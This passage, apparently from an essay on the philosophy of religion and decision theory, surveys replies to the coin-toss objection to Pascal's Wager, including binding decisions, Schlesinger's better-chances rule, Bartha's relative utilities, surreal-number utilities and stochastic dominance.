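Monton's dice roller makes a new decision after every loss, whereas Badici considers someone who decides once to follow a whole series of rolls. He compares this to configuring automatic updates. To rule out the possibility of overriding the configuration every Friday, he imagines that the person has irreversibly handed control of it to a system administrator.

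Someone who commits to Robertson's growing dice in this way has a 1/2 chance of ever rolling a 1. Badici notes that their decision is equivalent to tossing a fair coin once and believing only if it lands heads.

Monton's demand to choose again does not apply to a person who is truly bound, because they have no choice left to make when the series ends in unbelief. But it is hard to think of anything that could bind a person so tightly. A friend can toss a coin and book a flight for you, as in one of Zollman's examples, but no friend can stop you from taking up prayer next year. That would take something like a drug that permanently removed your capacity for belief. If you merely resolve to abide by the coin, you can reconsider after tails, so Monton's demand still applies.

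It would also be strange to want to be bound. As Zollman notes, someone who strictly prefers a toss to the act it selects will want to toss again, and binding prevents the second toss without removing the reason for it. Binding is still consistent with Pascal's premises, since a binding toss and an ordinary one both have infinite expected utility. A binding decision therefore escapes Monton's demand, though hardly anyone could make one.

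### The St. Petersburg game and supertasks

Badici also draws on the St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle about infinite expected value. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected value of the game is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

With probability 1, the coin will eventually land heads and you will leave with a finite prize. But according to the theory, the game is worth more than any finite sum.

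With a six-sided die, the probability of losing forever is zero. Badici argues that this is not enough to avoid the trouble with Robertson's dice, just as the zero probability of endless tails is not enough to solve the St. Petersburg paradox.

The comparison counts somewhat against Monton's final step, in which the roller skips the rolls and adopts the result they expect. A St. Petersburg player who reasoned this way would swap the game for one of its prizes, and every prize is worth less than the game. So a process need not have the same value as the result it is certain to reach. In Pascal's problem, though, rolling and believing are both worth ∞, so the comparison shows that Monton's step needs an argument, but not that it is wrong.

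A different doubt comes from the literature on supertasks. Badici cites Max Black and James Thomson, who argued in the 1950s that nobody could complete infinitely many separate acts. Thomson imagined a lamp whose switch someone presses infinitely often within two minutes, and asked whether the lamp is on or off at the end. Neither answer seems right, since each time the lamp goes on it goes off again, and vice versa. Rolling dice infinitely often is less puzzling, because the roller's state changes at most once. They end as a believer if any roll wins and as an unbeliever otherwise. But Black's more basic doubt, about whether anyone could finish an infinite series of acts, applies to both.

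Badici's charge is fair against the 2012 reply, because that reply uses uncountably many rolls, whereas the coin-toss objection needs only a coin. The charge is less fair against Monton's original argument, in which 50 rolls of a six-sided die make belief almost certain.

### Deliberating instead of choosing

Hájek has since found an objection that doesn't rely on a coin, die or date. As Hájek and Jackson present it, you are deliberating about whether to wager for God, and you think there is some chance that you will decide to. Deliberating then already has infinite expected utility, so you seem to have no reason to stop. This would also answer Monton's question about what to do after a losing roll, since you could deliberate about whether to wager.

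Several philosophers hold that you cannot rationally assign probabilities to your own options while deliberating about them. If they are right, the expected utility of deliberating is undefined. Hájek rejects their view but argues that it would not save Pascal's argument anyway. An infinite quantity is not greater than an undefined one, so wagering for God would still not have the highest expected utility.

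The argument helps only people whose deliberation might end in belief. Someone certain to deliberate until death is no better off than someone certain to postpone every time.

### Preferring the better chance

All these objections rely on ties between infinite expected utilities. George Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that when acts tie in this way, one should choose the act most likely to win the prize. The table applies his rule to the main options, again supposing that God exists with probability 0.1. The last column uses ω, an infinite number from the surreal-utility approach described below.

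| Option | Chance of salvation | Expected utility with ∞ | Infinite part of expected utility with ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe now | 0.1 | ∞ | 0.1ω |
| Roll one six-sided die until it lands 1, if death does not intervene | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | ∞ | 0.1ω |
| Believe in 50 years, with a 60% chance of surviving | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | ∞ | 0.06ω |
| Believe if a coin lands heads | 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 | ∞ | 0.05ω |
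| Complete Robertson's series | 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 | ∞ | 0.05ω |
| Believe if one roll of a six-sided die lands 1 | 0.1 × 1/6 ≈ 0.017 | ∞ | about 0.017ω |
| Never believe | 0 | finite | 0 |

Believing now is better than both the coin toss and the 50-year delay, and showing this doesn't require an infinite series of rolls. Endless rolling is the only alternative that does as well as believing now, and only for someone who cannot die before becoming a believer. If the roller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying between rolls, the chance of becoming a believer before dying is 99.95%, and the chance of salvation falls from 0.1 to 0.09995.

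Roy Sorensen objected that Schlesinger's rule is ad hoc. The rule of maximizing expected utility is supported by a theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will rank gambles by their expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, the complaint is that Schlesinger's rule lacks this kind of support.

Hájek and Jackson add that the rule makes it harder to say what a person's options are. If you can't be sure of carrying out a decision to believe, you have to ask whether trying, intending or something else gives you the best chance. Pascal's table does not list any of these.

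Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, argues that the rule fails for people who assign no exact probability to God's existence. If yours ranges from 0.05 to 0.2, believing now gives a chance of salvation in the same range, and a coin toss gives one between 0.025 and 0.1. The ranges overlap, and Neiva sees no principled way to pick the numbers to compare. But both chances depend on the same unknown probability, and the coin toss always gives half the chance that belief does, so one can rank them without knowing the exact figure. Neiva's worry has more force when two options depend on different uncertain quantities, such as a coin's unknown bias and a person's unknown chance of surviving 50 years.

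### Measuring everything against salvation

Bartha answers the charge that Schlesinger's rule is ad hoc. He replaces the utility of a single outcome with a ratio, the utility of A relative to B, measured from a base point Z that is no better than either. For ordinary outcomes this is

(utility of A − utility of Z) / (utility of B − utility of Z)

Bartha allows for infinite value by defining the ratio through preferences between gambles. A is infinitely good relative to B if you would give up B for a gamble between A and Z, however small the chance of A.

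Relative to salvation, salvation has value 1 and every earthly outcome has value 0. The expected relative utility of believing now is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and that of a coin toss is 0.05. These are the figures in the table's second column, so maximizing expected relative utility gives the same ranking as Schlesinger's rule.

Bartha keeps four of the five standard axioms and drops only continuity. Under one of the four, the better-chances condition, you should prefer the gamble with the better chance of the better prize. This is Schlesinger's rule without any restriction to finite prizes. The condition was part of decision theory before anyone used it to defend Pascal, which answers a possible complaint that Bartha has assumed what he wanted to prove. The arithmetic of ∞ violates the condition, as Jeffrey's example of unequal chances of heaven showed.

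Bartha acknowledges a drawback. Anyone who calls salvation infinitely good relative to earthly outcomes already prefers any chance of salvation to any of those outcomes. The argument therefore assumes this preference and shows that it is coherent, which offers little to an unbeliever who doesn't share it.

### Infinite numbers that respond to probability

Another approach keeps a single utility for each outcome but replaces ∞ with an infinite number that obeys the usual rules of arithmetic. John Conway's surreal numbers include such a number, ω, which is larger than every ordinary number. Half of ω is smaller than ω, and ω + 1 is larger. Hájek had suggested using surreal numbers in the wager, and Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, built a decision theory on them, with a theorem like the one that supports ordinary expected utility.

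They illustrate the advantage with three coin tosses that each pay an infinite reward for heads. Tails pays nothing in the first, 10,000 in the second and −10,000 in the third. All three are worth ∞ in the old arithmetic. With surreal numbers they are worth 0.5ω, 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000, so the theory can rank the second toss highest.

In Pascal's problem, believing now is worth 0.1ω plus a finite amount, and a coin toss is worth 0.05ω plus a finite amount. The difference, 0.05ω, is greater than any earthly pleasure. If having a beer before you convert adds even a one in a billion chance of dying an unbeliever, it lowers the expected value by 0.0000000001ω, which is still infinite, so converting first is better. If waiting carried no risk, the infinite parts would be equal and the choice would depend on the finite parts. Someone who enjoyed unbelief more would then do better to wait.

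Surreal numbers also include infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Hájek notes that a person whose probability for God is 1/ω would value the chance of salvation at only 1/ω × ω = 1. The surreal wager therefore fails for some people who give God a positive probability.

Jackson and Rogers do not use infinite numbers in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*. With an example much like Jeffrey's, they argue that something is wrong with a theory that ranks a 0.000001 chance of reaching one heaven equally with a 0.999999 chance of reaching another that is just as happy.

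Their remedy is to treat heaven as a finite amount of happiness per year, calculate the expected utilities for longer and longer periods, and see what ratio they approach. If heaven is worth one unit a year and a life of unbelief is worth 1,000 units more than a life of belief, then after 1,000 years in heaven belief has gained an expected 100 units and the coin toss 550 (50 from heaven and 500 from unbelief). After a million years, belief has gained 100,000 and the coin toss 50,500, and the ratio approaches 2 to 1 as the period grows.

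Neither of these theories yields Pascal's conclusion once other religions are included. In Jackson and Rogers's main example, a man gives atheism a probability of 0.5, Islam 0.03 and Christianity 0.01, with the rest divided among five other worldviews. Under their method, he should choose Islam. Chen and Rubio likewise conclude that the best bet depends on how probable one finds each god.

### Stochastic dominance

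The philosopher Christian Tarsney also objects that expected utility theory ranks unequal chances of the same infinite payoff equally. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a different general rule of rejecting any option that another stochastically dominates. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching at least one. A 0.9 chance of salvation dominates a 0.1 chance when the alternative to salvation is the same in both cases.

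Dominance requires only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, so salvation can be at the top without being given a number. But on its own, dominance supports Pascal's argument less than the other rules do. Suppose that a life of unbelief is worth 10 units and a life of belief is worth 0 if God does not exist. Believing now gives a 0.1 chance of getting at least 10, since only salvation is worth that much. The coin toss gives a 0.55 chance, 0.5 from tails and 0.05 from heads followed by salvation. But believing now gives the higher chance of salvation, so neither option dominates the other. Belief is sure to dominate only if it requires no earthly sacrifice, and Pascal wanted an argument that works even if it requires one.

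Tarsney shows that when people are uncertain enough about how much value the world already contains, an option with a higher expected utility can dominate its rivals. But his proof concerns finite payoffs, and he welcomes the result that dominance often permits people to decline tiny chances of enormous payoffs. An unbeliever who thinks there is a one in a billion chance that God exists could find support in his theory for declining the wager.

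### Can anything be better than salvation?

Hájek accepts that surreal utilities make the argument valid, but he does not think they capture what Pascal meant. The symbol ∞ fits Pascal's remark that adding one to infinity adds nothing, so it suits a reward that nothing could improve on, but it makes the coin toss as good as belief. With ω, the coin toss is worse than belief, but the reward could be improved, since ω + 1 is greater than ω and 2ω is greater still. Hájek concludes that Pascal needs something "seemingly impossible", a utility that addition cannot increase but that a smaller probability can reduce.

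Michael Rota replies that salvation might be the best thing possible for human beings as they are, even if we can conceive of something greater. Sylvia Wenmackers observes that a larger number on the utility scale need not correspond to any reward that could exist. Her point seems right, but Bartha sides with Hájek because Pascal thought of salvation as absolutely unsurpassable, not merely as the best prize on offer.

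Bartha believes that his ratios meet both of Hájek's conditions. A half chance of salvation has a relative utility of 1/2, while salvation plus an apple can have a relative utility of 1, the same as salvation alone. But the ratio is also 1 for someone who slightly prefers salvation with the apple, provided they would not risk salvation to get it. A ratio of 1 is therefore compatible with the belief that nothing is better than salvation, but does not imply it. According to Chen and Rubio, Herzberg's *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (2011) also offers a model that meets both conditions, using a different system of infinite numbers.

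Others would rather give up Pascal's theology. Chen and Rubio doubt that it is rational to be indifferent between salvation with an apple and salvation without one. Jackson and Rogers find the claim that salvation is the best thing possible much less plausible than the claim that a 0.9 chance of heaven is better than a 0.1 chance. Hájek and Jackson, in their recent survey, leave it unclear whether one can answer the coin-toss objection while still holding that salvation is the best thing possible. They suggest that the choice depends on whether one cares more about Pascal's own argument or the best version of it.

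Hájek proposed a version that keeps ∞ for salvation and gives damnation a utility of −∞. Believing now is still worth ∞, but the coin toss and the 50-year delay both include ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. This removes the tie, but it does not clearly make belief the better choice. Hájek himself argues, in discussing deliberation, that ∞ does not exceed an undefined quantity, so this version needs a rule against choosing options with undefined expected utility. Such a rule might exclude belief as well, because a believer with a 1% chance of losing their faith also faces both infinite outcomes. Hájek and Jackson object on historical grounds that an infinite punishment conflicts with Pascal's remark about God's justice and mercy.

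Another version of the wager makes the reward very large but finite. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's audience is finite, so there is a smallest positive probability that anyone in it assigns to God's existence. Suppose that this probability is one in a trillion, and that a life of unbelief is worth a million units more than a life of belief, leaving salvation aside. If salvation is worth two quintillion units, even the most sceptical member of the audience can expect two million units from salvation by believing. For everyone in the audience, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is then worth less than simply believing.

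Short delays are harder to rule out. If the sceptic has 50 years to live, each week of unbelief is worth about 385 units more than a week of belief. If the chance of dying that week is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from waiting is 200 units, so the sceptic does better to put off belief until next week. A larger reward would reverse this result, but no finite reward is large enough to rule out every delay that carries some risk, however small.
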